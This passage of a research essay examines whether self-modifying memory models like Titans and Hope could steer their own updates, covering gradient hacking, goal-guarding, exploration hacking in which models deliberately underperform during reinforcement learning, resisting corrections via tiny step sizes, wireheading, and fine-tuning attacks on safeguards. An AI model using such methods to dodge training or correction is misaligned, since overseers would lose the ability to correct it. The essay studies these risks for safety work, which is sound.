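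As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice now leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice. In the two simple experiments, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level without an outer loop. However, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time in populations of ten with an outer step after every inner step. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies come to differ, so the best behavior in one is no longer best in another.

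Context swapping would be a poor fit for Titans in any case, because it stops a learner from benefiting from its own earlier steps, and the purpose of a memory is to provide that benefit.

### Does this carry over to Titans?

Population-based training copies whole learners according to their scores, so it rewards anything that raised the score, including a learner's effects on later data. The meta-gradient in Titans can assign credit only along paths that the outer loop differentiates. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so the model's outputs cannot change the next token and there is no incentive to influence the text.

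The longer horizon carries over to the memory. Suppose a self-modifying model has a one-number memory that starts at 0 and a step size of 0.25, and its second token pairs a key of 1 with a value of 1. If the first token leaves the step size alone, the memory reaches 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. If the first token raises the step size to 0.5, the memory reaches 1, and the error is 0. The change doesn't improve the prediction at the first token, but the meta-gradient still reinforces it. The outer loop thus trains Hope to influence its own later updates, and the designers intended this selected influence.

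A model could learn to influence outside data if the outer loop scored the consequences of its outputs, as reinforcement learning does for an agent. The REINFORCE experiment is the closest parallel, since REINFORCE adjusts weights along an estimated gradient instead of copying learners. An agent with a Titans-style memory, if trained on the consequences of its outputs, might learn to seek out observations that update its memory usefully. This need not be bad, since a student who chooses helpful books does something similar. It would be a problem if the agent scored well by avoiding information that people wanted it to learn from. There seems to be no published test of this with Titans or Hope.

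### What gradient hacking would require

In AI safety, "gradient hacking" means that a model deliberately causes gradient descent to update it in a particular way. Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) uses the term for a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer, which has a different objective from the outer loop's and behaves well in training to keep that objective from being changed. Hubinger suggests that the model could check whether its objective is still intact and perform very badly if not. Gradient descent would then leave the objective unchanged, since any change would raise the loss.

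A toy version helps to show the difficulty. Suppose one weight, g, encodes the objective. It stands at 1, and the loss is (g − 3)², so gradient descent would move it to 3. The model adds a penalty to its own performance:

loss = (g − 3)² + c(g − 1)²

With c at 100, g settles at about 1.02 instead of 3. But c also depends on the model's weights. Once g leaves 1, a smaller c would lower the loss, so gradient descent slowly weakens the penalty too. An abrupt check, where the model fails only once g has moved by more than 0.1, works less well. The gradient at 1 is still −4, so a step size of 0.05 carries g to 1.2. The check has then failed to protect the objective, and gradient descent pushes strongly toward removing it. A commenter on Hubinger's post raised this objection. Another commenter had trained a network to misread certain handwritten digits while keeping its gradients on those digits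 at zero, hoping that further training couldn't correct the error. It did, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard to prevent this.

In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), Ngo also doubts that a model could create a lasting trap of this kind. A network has so many weights that the loss nearly always still falls in some direction, and gradient descent will eventually change whatever produces the sabotage. The sabotage might still last long enough to matter, for instance until the developer deploys the model.

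Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes such methods from simply scoring well in training so that gradient descent changes the model less. Scoring well may not protect the model's aims. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine continually adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Even if the altruist stacks as well as possible from the first day, they might well come to love bricks and lose interest in giving the money away.

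To protect its goal more firmly, a model would need to know its own goal and be able to commit itself to a policy of failing if that goal changed. The policy would have to respond to tiny changes in the goal, because gradients reflect the effects of tiny changes in the weights. The model would also have to stop gradient descent from deleting the policy. Carlsmith thinks this would be "pretty hard", at least for models that are not wildly superhuman, but leaves the question open because the main arguments for expecting deceptive models don't depend on it.

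### Models that influence their own training

Recent experiments have tested a related question, whether language models can influence their own training data and rewards, but not whether they can influence the update formula.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies models that hold back during reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three attempts score 0 and one scores 1, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the successful attempt. If the model never succeeds, every attempt scores 0, none is above average, and the rewards give training nothing to reinforce.

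Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on certain tasks, and the models kept doing so through further reinforcement learning while performing normally on related tasks. So a model can steer this kind of training, though here people had supplied the strategy. A short course of supervised training on correct examples restored the hidden abilities, which makes sense because the model no longer chose its own training data. The researchers also gave ordinary frontier models information about their training. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back, and did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in the prompt. Jang and colleagues conclude that the main thing current models lack is the tendency to act on such reasoning.

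*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) describes a friendlier possibility, that an Anthropic model strengthened its own good values. Starlight credits the idea to a writer called Janus. If the model explained its answers in terms of good motives, reinforcement learning would strengthen the explanation along with the answer. Starlight argues for this hypothesis but does not test it. Work on inoculation prompting, a technique from Anthropic's fellows program, shows that the text around a training example can change what a model learns from it. Models trained on flawed answers, such as code that cheats on its tests, picked up less of the flaw when the training prompts openly asked for it. Researchers wrote those prompts, however, whereas in the hypothesis the model produces the surrounding text itself.

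Incidental influence on later training can look much like deliberate steering from outside. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), one model seemed to pass on a preference for owls to models that learned from its output, and traits can spread this way even after researchers have removed them from the data. A model's effect on later training is therefore weak evidence that it had a strategy.

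### What a self-modifying design makes easier

To steer its updates on purpose, a model would need access to the update, knowledge of what a change would do, and a motive for making it. Hope has much more access than an ordinary model because its memories produce the targets, step sizes and retention for their own next update. During training, an ordinary model affects its updates only through its outputs and the loss. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith lists a model's lack of access to its own weights as one barrier to gradient hacking.

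This access is enough to let a learner resist a correction. Suppose a one-number memory holds 1, and the text repeatedly pairs a key of 1 with a corrected value of −1.

| Step size | Start | After 3 corrections | After 10 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

In Hope, all five memories use the same step size, including the memory that produces it. If that memory returns almost 0 for a certain kind of text, that text can't train it to return anything larger. If retention is close to 1, the near-zero step size lasts until other text changes it or the context ends. One review of Hubinger's post suggests that lasting gradient hacking would need some kind of fixed point, and this is a simple example. The limit that Peng and colleagues added to keep their version stable wouldn't prevent it, because that limit only stops step sizes from becoming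 too large.

A model could reach this state without predicting the consequences. For example, the outer loop might have trained it to ignore noisy text, and the correction might resemble noise. Deliberate steering would require some part of the model to predict how a smaller step size now would affect its behavior later. Hope may make such predictions easier, since its update formula is fixed and the effects appear within the same text. But its memories change one another, which makes their state after thousands of tokens hard to predict. Ngo expects gradient hacking to have stronger effects if a model knows its step size or can leave itself lasting notes, and Hope produces its step size and has a memory.

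A learner would also need a motive to steer its own updates. *Deceptive Alignment*, part of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on this problem, gives the first condition for deceptive alignment as an objective that extends across parameter updates, so the objective must concern what happens after an update, not just the current output. Nothing in Hope's design supplies such an objective, and no experiment has found one there. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* treats gradient hacking as harder than deceptive alignment for a similar reason. Gradient hacking requires everything deceptive alignment does, plus an effective way for the AI to manipulate the design of its own mind.

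### The case against worrying about Hope

Self-generated targets sound more like self-direction than they are. Behrouz and colleagues show that ordinary backpropagation fits the same description:

new W = W + η × (error signal) × (input)

The error signal, which determines how a layer's output should change, depends on the network's current weights. In this sense every network trained by gradient descent produces its own targets, but few people would say that it controls its own training. The outer loop also optimized the starting states of Hope's memories for prediction. A model that ignored useful corrections would predict worse on any training text that contained them.

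In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models whose self-assigned grades determined their reward learned to give themselves perfect grades and ignore the task. Separating the reward from the grades mostly solved the problem. Hope's pretraining already has this separation. The outer loop scores the model's predictions against the actual text, so a memory can't improve the score just by setting itself an easy target.

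It's also unclear what the model would protect by steering its inner updates. The inner loop can't change an aim stored in the slow weights, and an aim stored in the fast weights normally disappears when the memory resets. Steering would therefore preserve an aim only if the aim was in the fast weights and the operator didn't reset them.

During training, the outer loop can change aims stored in the slow weights, and a self-modifying model has a little influence over this too. If the one-number memory starts at 0 and the key is 1, one update moves it to 2sv, where s is the step size and v is the value. Changing v therefore changes the result by 2s times as much. If the model lowers s from 0.25 to 0.01, the part of the meta-gradient that trains v through this update is 25 times weaker for the same prediction error. However, the outer loop also trains the weights that produce s, and it will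 raise s if learning from that text improves prediction. The developers still control the outer loop's own step size.

This reply is weaker for models that keep what they learn. In the sleep method for Hope, changes move into lasting weights, and during the dreaming stage the model writes some of its own training examples. Ngo also lists this among the conditions that could make gradient hacking much more effective. The reward for each example depends only on its immediate effect on a copy of the model, so it would not reflect an effect that appeared several sleep periods later.

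## Does safety training constrain the update rule?

Post-training can change almost every learned part of the update rule in a Titans-like model. But no published study seems to have tested whether safety training, the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful behavior, constrains a meta-learned update rule. The evidence is indirect. Some researchers have post-trained fast-weight models to remember better, and others have trained ordinary models to stay safe after further changes to their weights.

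### What post-training can reach

Post-training continues the outer loop with new data and a new loss. In Titans, it doesn't change the designers' formulas, but it can adjust the gates, the memory's starting weights, and the matrices that produce the keys and values, unless the developer freezes them. For example, it could train a model to store a user's prohibitions firmly, or to learn very little from text that resembles an attempt to manipulate it. In Hope, memories produce the keys, values and gates, and post-training can set only the starting state of those memories because the text the model reads then changes them.

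Safety training may provide no signal for such changes, though. A typical example is a short harmful request followed by a refusal, and a model can learn to refuse through its attention and feed-forward layers without using the memory. In end-to-end test-time training, the first inner update comes after about a thousand tokens. A 300-token example ends before that, so its loss can't depend on how the model learns. Training on such examples would still change the weights from which the inner loop starts. This might change later learning as a side effect, but the loss wouldn't measure that change.

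Titans updates its memory even on short examples, but these barely test how long an instruction stays in memory. Short dialogues, like the 4,000-token sequences in pretraining, give the outer loop little training signal to lower a forgetting rate that would erase the instruction later in a long session.

Longer examples would help safety training shape an update rule only if they were sessions in which a model receives instructions, corrections and bad influences, and its later behavior shows how these affected it. In a comment on Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), a reader points out that the long texts used in training are mostly books, PDFs and snippets joined together, and that they rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it.

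### Does the gradient pass through the updates?

Even with long sessions, post-training can shape how the model learns only if the meta-gradient passes through the inner updates. In the first one-number example, where one update moved M from 0 to 0.5, the meta-gradient for the step size was −2, so the outer loop raised the step size.

Now suppose the developer saves computation by treating the update as a constant, as if M would go up by 0.5 whatever the step size. The loss is still 0.25, but its slope with respect to the step size is 0, so post-training never changes the step size. The table shows the slopes for the other learned quantities, with the correct answer fixed at 1.

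| Learned quantity | Current setting | Slope with the gradient passing through the update | Slope with the update treated as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| Value | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Starting memory | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Query | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the shortcut, post-training can still change the memory's starting contents and how the model reads the memory, but not what the memory learns or how fast. The shortcut also exaggerates the effect of the starting contents, because it leaves out that the update undoes half of any change to them. A safety-trained model could therefore begin every session with good behavior stored in its memory, but still have an update rule that soon overwrites it.

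### Post-training for better recall

Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, let the gradient of an answer's loss pass back through thousands of tokens of memory updates. They post-trained LaCT (760 million parameters) and DeltaNet (1.3 billion) on event logs from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. In a log, a character might put a key in the pantry and later move it to the bedroom. After at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 more changes to the game world, they asked the model where the key was and trained it on the correct answer. Some questions were about facts that had stayed the same, and others were about facts that had changed, for which only the latest version counted as correct.

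The model answered each question on a temporary copy of its memory, so no answer leaked into the rest of the log. The formula for the inner update stayed the same, but training on the answer's loss could change how the model wrote the fact, how well later updates preserved it and how the model read it back. The table shows percentage scores on BABILong and on a RULER test that hides one fact in a long text.

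| Model | Post-training | BABILong | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT | None | 21.48 | 85.21 |
| LaCT | Events only | 25.60 | 87.39 |
| LaCT | Events and delayed questions | 31.08 | 88.85 |
| DeltaNet | None | 18.68 | 80.36 |
| DeltaNet | Events only | 21.16 | 80.24 |
| DeltaNet | Events and delayed questions | 22.48 | 83.52 |

These gains took only 128 outer updates, which suggests that post-training can change how well a fast-weight model uses its memory without a huge amount of data. The scores don't show whether the model had become better at writing and preserving facts or only at reading them. Kim and Kothari trained each version once, and they don't claim that the delay itself helped, since their timing experiments had mixed results. The questions also taught the models to give a short answer and stop, which may have raised the scores. DeltaNet got worse at some tasks, such as retrieving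 several values from a text of about 4,000 tokens, where it scored 14.5 percent, compared with 20.0 percent with events only.

A developer could adapt this method to safety. A training session might begin with an instruction like the earlier rule about emails, continue for thousands of tokens of other work, and then encourage the model to break the rule. The gradient of the loss on the model's response would flow back through the updates that had preserved or lost the rule. Some sessions would also have to withdraw the rule partway through, because otherwise the model might learn to keep every prohibition forever.

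Another approach addresses the fact that ordinary training always feeds the memory correct text, while in use the memory absorbs whatever the model has just written, including its mistakes. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LaCT and DeltaNet generate five-token continuations from eight points in each training text, favoring points where the next token was hard to predict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that produced internal activity similar to that produced by the true text.

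In post-training, the researchers nested this method inside ordinary fine-tuning. In each round, they updated the model on a prompt and then trained it on the answer. Both are outer-loop steps, and the paper describes no gradient from the second passing back through the first, so the nesting does not in itself train the model to learn better from prompts. The table shows average scores on questions about collections of documents, at lengths of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

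| Post-training | LaCT, SQuAD questions | LaCT, HotpotQA questions | DeltaNet, SQuAD questions | DeltaNet, HotpotQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.3 | 17.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Nested, with next-token prediction on the prompt | 21.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| Nested, with the new method on the prompt | 25.5 | 19.8 | 10.3 | 11.5 |

The new method scored highest in every column, although the smallest gaps could be due to chance because there were only 200 test questions at each length. Even the best LaCT version tested scored only 8.5 on the SQuAD questions at 16,000 tokens.

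Hwang and colleagues also compared DeltaNet's memory after processing its own response with its memory after processing the correct one. The two were more alike when the model had trained with their method in an earlier stage than when it had trained with next-token prediction alone. Either the updates had become less sensitive to mistakes or the model was making smaller ones. All their tests measure language ability, mostly with long texts, and none measures safety.

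### Adding safety without changing the rule

The nearest work to safety training on such a model is *Safin-1* (2026), from the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The team modified Qwen3.5, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet memories, to make Safin-1. They gave both models the same further training, including some safety examples, and then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In the 4-billion-parameter versions, the jailbreaks succeeded on average 7.25 percent of the time against Qwen3.5 and 6.65 percent against Safin-1. A model with a fast-weight memory can therefore refuse most harmful requests after ordinary training. But the tests used sets of jailbreak prompts rather than long sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether refusals survive thousands of inner updates.

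The team then froze the model and trained only some extra memory matrices, called a Safety State, on harmful and benign examples. Safin-1 also saves snapshots of its memory as it processes text. For each token, a learned router selects up to four matrices from the snapshots and the Safety State, and adds their outputs to the memory's usual output. The Safety State cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by 42.3 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model and by 52.3 percent in a 35-billion-parameter one. It also caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than a comparison method that trained small corrections to the model's weights.

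This training did not change the update rule, because the projections and gates stayed frozen. The Safety State has an advantage over ordinary memory because the text cannot overwrite it. But it competes with the snapshots for selection by the router, and longer texts produce more snapshots. Only a test late in a long session could show whether the router still selects it.

### Training for safety after an update

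An outer loop can also train a model to behave well after someone else has changed its weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with TAR, a method described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. At each outer step, TAR simulates attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps, scores the altered models for safety, and adjusts the original weights to improve that score. A second term in the loss preserves the model's other abilities.

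Backpropagating through all 64 steps might not be feasible for a large language model, so TAR treats the attacker's changes as a constant. In the one-number example, this shortcut prevented the outer loop from training the step size. That limitation matters less in TAR, because the attacker chooses the update rule and the developer can train only the starting weights.

The choice of outer loss made a large difference. When the outer loop maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise that loss sharply for the first few steps, and then the attacker recovered. When the outer loop instead rewarded uncertainty in the altered model's predictions, the defense eventually held for all 64 steps.

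Tamirisa and colleagues used this version to remove knowledge that might help someone build weapons. They measured such knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. The table shows their results for biology, averaged over 26 attacks. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

| Safeguard | Biology score before the attacks | Biology score after the attacks | General knowledge before the attacks |
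|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

The attacks ran for 500 steps by default, so the protection lasted well beyond the 64 steps used in training, but the model lost considerable general knowledge. Refusals were harder to protect. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against the original. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

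TAR held up less well in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open models. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under its worst attack. The model that Tamirisa and colleagues released reached a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended original did. But even before an attack, it scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with 45 percent for the original, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

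Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR themselves to three models. It reduced the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. Some defenses worked much better against a deliberately weakened attack. Booster, which was tuned for that attack, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack produced scores of at least 0.82 against every defense compared. These defenses worked best against changes similar to those they had trained for, much as a learned update rule can fail beyond its meta-training horizon.

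A Titans-like model is in some ways easier to protect than the open-weight models that TAR is meant to defend. Someone with an open model's weights can change any of them by any method, whereas a user of a service built on Titans can supply only text. That text changes only the memory, through a rule that the developer has trained and can limit. The developer could train on the same kind of update that will run during use, and could make the rule resist harmful changes. But a memory may go through many thousands of updates in a long session, far more than the 64 that TAR simulates.

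Ordinary safety training may not prepare a model for updates during use. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that brief test-time updates weakened refusals in several open models. People specified those updates by hand, so the finding is only indirect evidence about a rule that an outer loop has learned.

### When safety training no longer comes last

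Safety training is currently among the last changes developers make to a model's weights before release. A forum post from June 2026, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that models that keep learning would take away this "last-mover advantage". Developers can remove post-training tasks that would teach bad habits, but after release a model would learn from whatever its work happened to provide. The post compares this to a new phase of post-training whose objective is to do well at the assigned job. A model might change in the way people can when billing by the hour makes them less honest about their time, or when working in sales makes them better at manipulating others.

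Tests before release would also become less informative, because users might be using a model with months of experience that the tested version lacked. Developers could invent memories for the tests, but it would be hard to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. They could retest the model regularly, but that would be expensive. A model could also learn during use what its developers had deliberately left out of its pretraining data.

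Knoche adds that a safety-trained behavior could fail even if later learning did not oppose it. A model learns to refuse harmful requests using the concepts it has at the time. If later learning changes what the model counts as deception or harm, it may no longer recognize a request it would once have refused. In Titans, the slow weights that produce a refusal stay the same, but the memory affects the information that reaches them.

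Some existing methods train a model after post-training. Hwang and colleagues also applied theirs to the prompt during testing, before the model answered, which raised LaCT's average on the SQuAD questions from 25.5 to 27.0.

The main reply, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* itself makes, is that drift matters much less if the updates are bounded. Bounded updates can't take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. If the model stores what it learns as text, people can also read it and delete what they don't want. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests before release will be enough for models with these limits.

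This reply is strong for a Titans memory that resets after every session. Post-training is still the last change to everything that lasts, and each session starts from the state that the developers tested. But although a reset ends the drift, it doesn't limit how far the memory drifts during the session. Antonelli and colleagues' models discarded their updates after each answer, and their refusals still weakened. A fixed number of fast weights doesn't limit drift either, as the runaway one-number memory in the Hope example showed. A cap on how much the memory can change, or on how much it can affect the output, would be a more direct limit.

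Resets offer no protection if the operator saves the memory between sessions or the model moves its contents into lasting weights. The post calls it somewhat unlikely that companies will release models with unbounded, unreadable updates to the general public, but predicts open models of this kind once continual learning is widespread. If these turned out to be much more capable, they could put pressure on companies to follow. In a comment on Knoche's essay, Seth Herd, who has written about how memory affects alignment, reports being somewhat more optimistic than before about aligning such models, but still not very optimistic. Herd points out that nobody knows how much continual learning would break the assumptions behind current methods.

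Developers could also repeat safety training. The post suggests that a model could get a small amount of training in its intended character every day before it goes back into use. Continual learning might make it easier to correct a fault soon after it appears, although the post leaves open whether methods that teach new skills well would teach good values equally well. For a model with a learned update rule, repeated training would have the same limits as the first round. If the examples were short, or the gradient did not pass through the inner updates, the training could correct the model's current behavior without changing how it learns from the next day's work.

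## How can we test what an update rule is aiming at?

A developer who has post-trained a fast-weight model still has to find out how it will learn from new text. The most direct way is to examine the components of the update rule.

### Reading the rule

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to act as optimizers on four small problems, the largest being a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. Each optimizer received the gradient for a weight and returned a change to that weight. All four had a lower average loss over a run than three standard hand-designed optimizers that the researchers had tuned for each problem.

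To see what an optimizer was doing, the researchers held its internal state fixed, fed it a range of gradients and recorded its response to each. The table shows how three hand-written rules with a step size of 0.1 would respond to the same test.

| Gradient | Plain gradient descent | With momentum from earlier steps | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
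| 2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 10 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

The learned optimizers used both momentum, which shifts every response by the same amount, and clipping, which stops a large gradient from causing a large change. Two of the four also contained a step-size schedule. With only zeros as input, their internal state kept changing, and their effective step size rose and then fell.

The best evidence came from an optimizer for linear regression. It behaved almost linearly near the state where it settled, so researchers could split its behavior into components, each with its own momentum and step size. One component's momentum and step size matched the best hand-tuned values, and running that component alone reproduced the whole optimizer's behavior almost exactly.

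The digit optimizer responded less to very large gradients than to moderately large ones, and nobody knows whether this helps. It also used different step sizes for different layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since the optimizer might be responding to something else that varies with depth.

*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) fits an equation, in one case with 20 constants, to a learned optimizer's behavior. The equation uses only a limited number of past gradients, so it would miss any information the optimizer retains from before then.

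Larger rules are harder to interpret. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) describes VeLO as using one network to generate the weights of another. VeLO's inputs include the iteration number and momentum over several timescales, so a plot of its response against the gradient would show only a small part of its behavior. In reinforcement learning, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that a learned rule had converged on something like a value function, an estimate of future reward. The rule updated this estimate using its own later estimates, a standard technique that nobody had written into it.

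Knowing how an update rule works doesn't show what it is aiming at, because momentum, clipping and schedules would help with almost any loss. In Titans, the update formula is public, but we don't know how the model turns tokens into keys, values and gates. In *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026) examined one such gate in a small Gated DeltaNet. The model read examples of three mathematical functions, then a few examples showing which function it would need, and then the whole text again. On the second reading, the gate that sets how strongly the memory updates varied with the function the model needed. The researchers used these patterns to choose 21 of 52 tokens for another model to reread. That model's average error was 0.0049, compared with a median of 0.0174 for models that read everything once.

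Gate readings can show what a model treats as important, but averaging them removes this information. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports that the memory in a 1.4-billion-parameter model kept an average of about 95 percent of its old contents per update, with an average write strength of about 0.5. A rule that stored true claims and one that stored repeated claims could both produce those averages.

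A model that keeps learning also has to be examined repeatedly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes "differential interpretability", which would check whether a known safety mechanism had survived the latest updates. If researchers had identified 50 features that implement refusal, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of testing the model on many prompts. The methods are immature. Even for ordinary models, comparing saved versions to explain behavior is relatively new, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

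### Disturbing the inner loop

An intervention changes one part of the inner loop to test which outcomes depend on it. Hu's frozen updates were one example, and they had a problem common to most such tests. Removing the memory's self-correction changed the size of each update as well as its direction, and the size alone might have caused the damage. Hu therefore rescaled the updates to their original size. The smaller model's perplexity was 13.13 with rescaling and 13.15 without it, so size was not the main cause. Freezing a gate in Titans would require a similar control.

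*Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (Mia and Amini, 2026) changed how fast the memories in Qwen3.5 decay. Doubling the forgetting rate changes a per-token retention of 0.99 to 0.99², so a stored item's half-life falls from about 69 tokens to 34 if nothing overwrites it first. After this change, three models wrote 12.2 to 22.6 percent less reasoning on a set of math problems, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower forgetting made them write more, and accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons.

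Accuracy may have stayed steady under faster forgetting for reasons other than the models defending correct answers. Qwen3.5 rescales each memory's output to a standard size, so an output of (3, 4) and a faded output of (1.5, 2) have the same effect. Its attention layers can also still access the whole text. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 66.5 to 76.0 percent, mainly because more of its answers fitted within the length limit.

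A memory can also return to its old state without having a goal, just as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. Suppose a one-number memory with a step size of 0.25 holds 1, and an operator sets it to 0 while the text keeps pairing a key of 1 with a value of 1. The memory climbs back toward 1, as it did when it first learned the pair. If the text switched to a value of −1, the memory would move there just as readily.

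Slow revision can look like resistance too. Hu works out what a delta-rule memory returns after reading an old claim r times and a conflicting claim r times. If s is the step size, the key has length 1, the loss has a factor of ½ and the two values are unrelated vectors, then

strength of old claim = q(1 − q), strength of new claim = 1 − q, where q = (1 − s)^r

With a step size of 0.1, three readings of a claim followed by three of its correction leave the claim at a strength of 0.20 and the correction at 0.27. With twenty readings of each, the strengths are 0.11 and 0.88. A model that still partly retains a claim after three corrections may simply have a small step size. Hu did not test trained language models on contradictory facts and names this as a next step.

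Researchers can also block the usual route to an outcome and check whether the model reaches it another way, which is the stronger sign of an aim mentioned earlier. Suppose an operator caps the step size whenever a model reads a certain instruction. If the model then started copying the instruction into its own output, where it could read it again, a simple filter would be a poor explanation. The copying could still be a habit from training, so researchers would have to try several kinds of block, including some unlike anything in the training data.

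Swapping memories between two copies of a model can show where a behavior is stored, though not what the update rule is aiming at. Researchers could run the copies on different documents, swap their memories, and then run both on neutral text. If each copy now behaves as the other did before the swap, the fast weights hold the difference. If both copies drift toward the same behavior, the slow weights are producing it. There seems to be no published test of this kind on Titans or Hope.

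### Following a model over a long run

Some changes appear only after a lot of experience, so pre-release tests would miss them. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so over thousands of sessions the assistant learns to give way whenever anyone objects.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes testing the whole course of learning. Evaluators would run many copies of a system through long streams of experience, which could be scripted, come from simulated users or depend on the system's own choices. At regular intervals they would pause learning and test what the system can do and what it tends to do. They could then train a monitor on these records to forecast how a deployed copy will change. The paper cites an early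 example of forecasting, a Bayesian model that predicts a language model's behavior as evidence builds up in its context.

Both parts of the proposal could fail. If each update doubles a small difference between two memories, a difference of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten updates, and forecasts become useless. A system may also have several states it can settle into and never leave. In Hope, a step size stuck near zero could be one of them. A single test stream that led there would reveal the problem, but evaluators couldn't rule it out however many good runs they saw.

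Testing can also change the system. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that a model may overfit to repeated evaluations. For a fast-weight memory, a fairly easy remedy is to test a copy and then discard it, much as Kim and Kothari did with their questions. The copy should sometimes keep learning during the test, because a frozen copy can't show how the model responds to a correction. But copying doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test and behaving differently.

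Chan also suggests metamorphic tests, which check that an irrelevant change to the input leaves the behavior the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Evaluators don't need to know the right answer in advance, which is useful when it keeps changing. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these tests to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

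At least one small study has tried repeated testing. *LiSA* (2026) simulates several days of use for a guardrail, a system that decides whether to allow or refuse a request. After each day, the guardrail learns from its mistakes, and the researchers test it on a fixed set of cases that it never learns from. They also flip some feedback labels at random to imitate unreliable users. However, this system updates a stored memory, not fast weights, and there seems to be no comparable study of a Titans-style model.

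### Limiting what the rule can do

Operators who can't determine a rule's aim can still limit its effects. VisionHOPE caps step sizes for stability, but a cap also slows harmful learning. If the one-number memory's step size is capped at 0.01 instead of 0.25, halving the error takes about 34 updates instead of one. A false claim must then be repeated many more times to have the same effect, but so must a useful correction.

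A cap only delays a persistent source, so the Oxford piece also proposes drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. "Too far" is hard to define. Mia and Amini changed how long a model with 2 billion parameters reasoned by altering only 288 numbers in it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend contractive update rules, which bring copies with different histories closer together when they read the same text. Suppose two one-number memories hold 0 and 4, and both read the same key-value pairs with a key of 1 and a step size of 0.25. The gap halves at every update and is about 0.004 after ten. Evaluators could then predict the memory from recent text alone. But a strongly contractive memory is predictable because it forgets earlier text, and the gap might have been the only trace of an instruction that one copy had received and the other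 hadn't.

Resets have a similar drawback. The game-playing agent with a self-referential matrix lost all the benefit of self-modification when Irie and colleagues reset it every 50 steps. Snapshots are more selective because an operator can return to a saved state after noticing a problem, but this discards everything the model learned after the snapshot. If the operator also saved the text the model read during that time, the model could reread it without the harmful passage and rebuild the rest of its memory. This works less well for an agent because its later experience may result from the harmful change.

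*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) automates the fallback for physical systems. A trusted controller takes over when the learning controller can't keep the system safe, and returns control once the system is close enough to a target state. An operator could similarly switch a language model back to its tested memory, but no measure of a language model's safety is as simple as distance from a target.

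Limiting what a learned update rule controls doesn't always make it less capable. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2, whose users set the step size, carries over to large tasks, while its predecessor Celo, which learned its own step-size schedule, did not.

### An experiment with two rules

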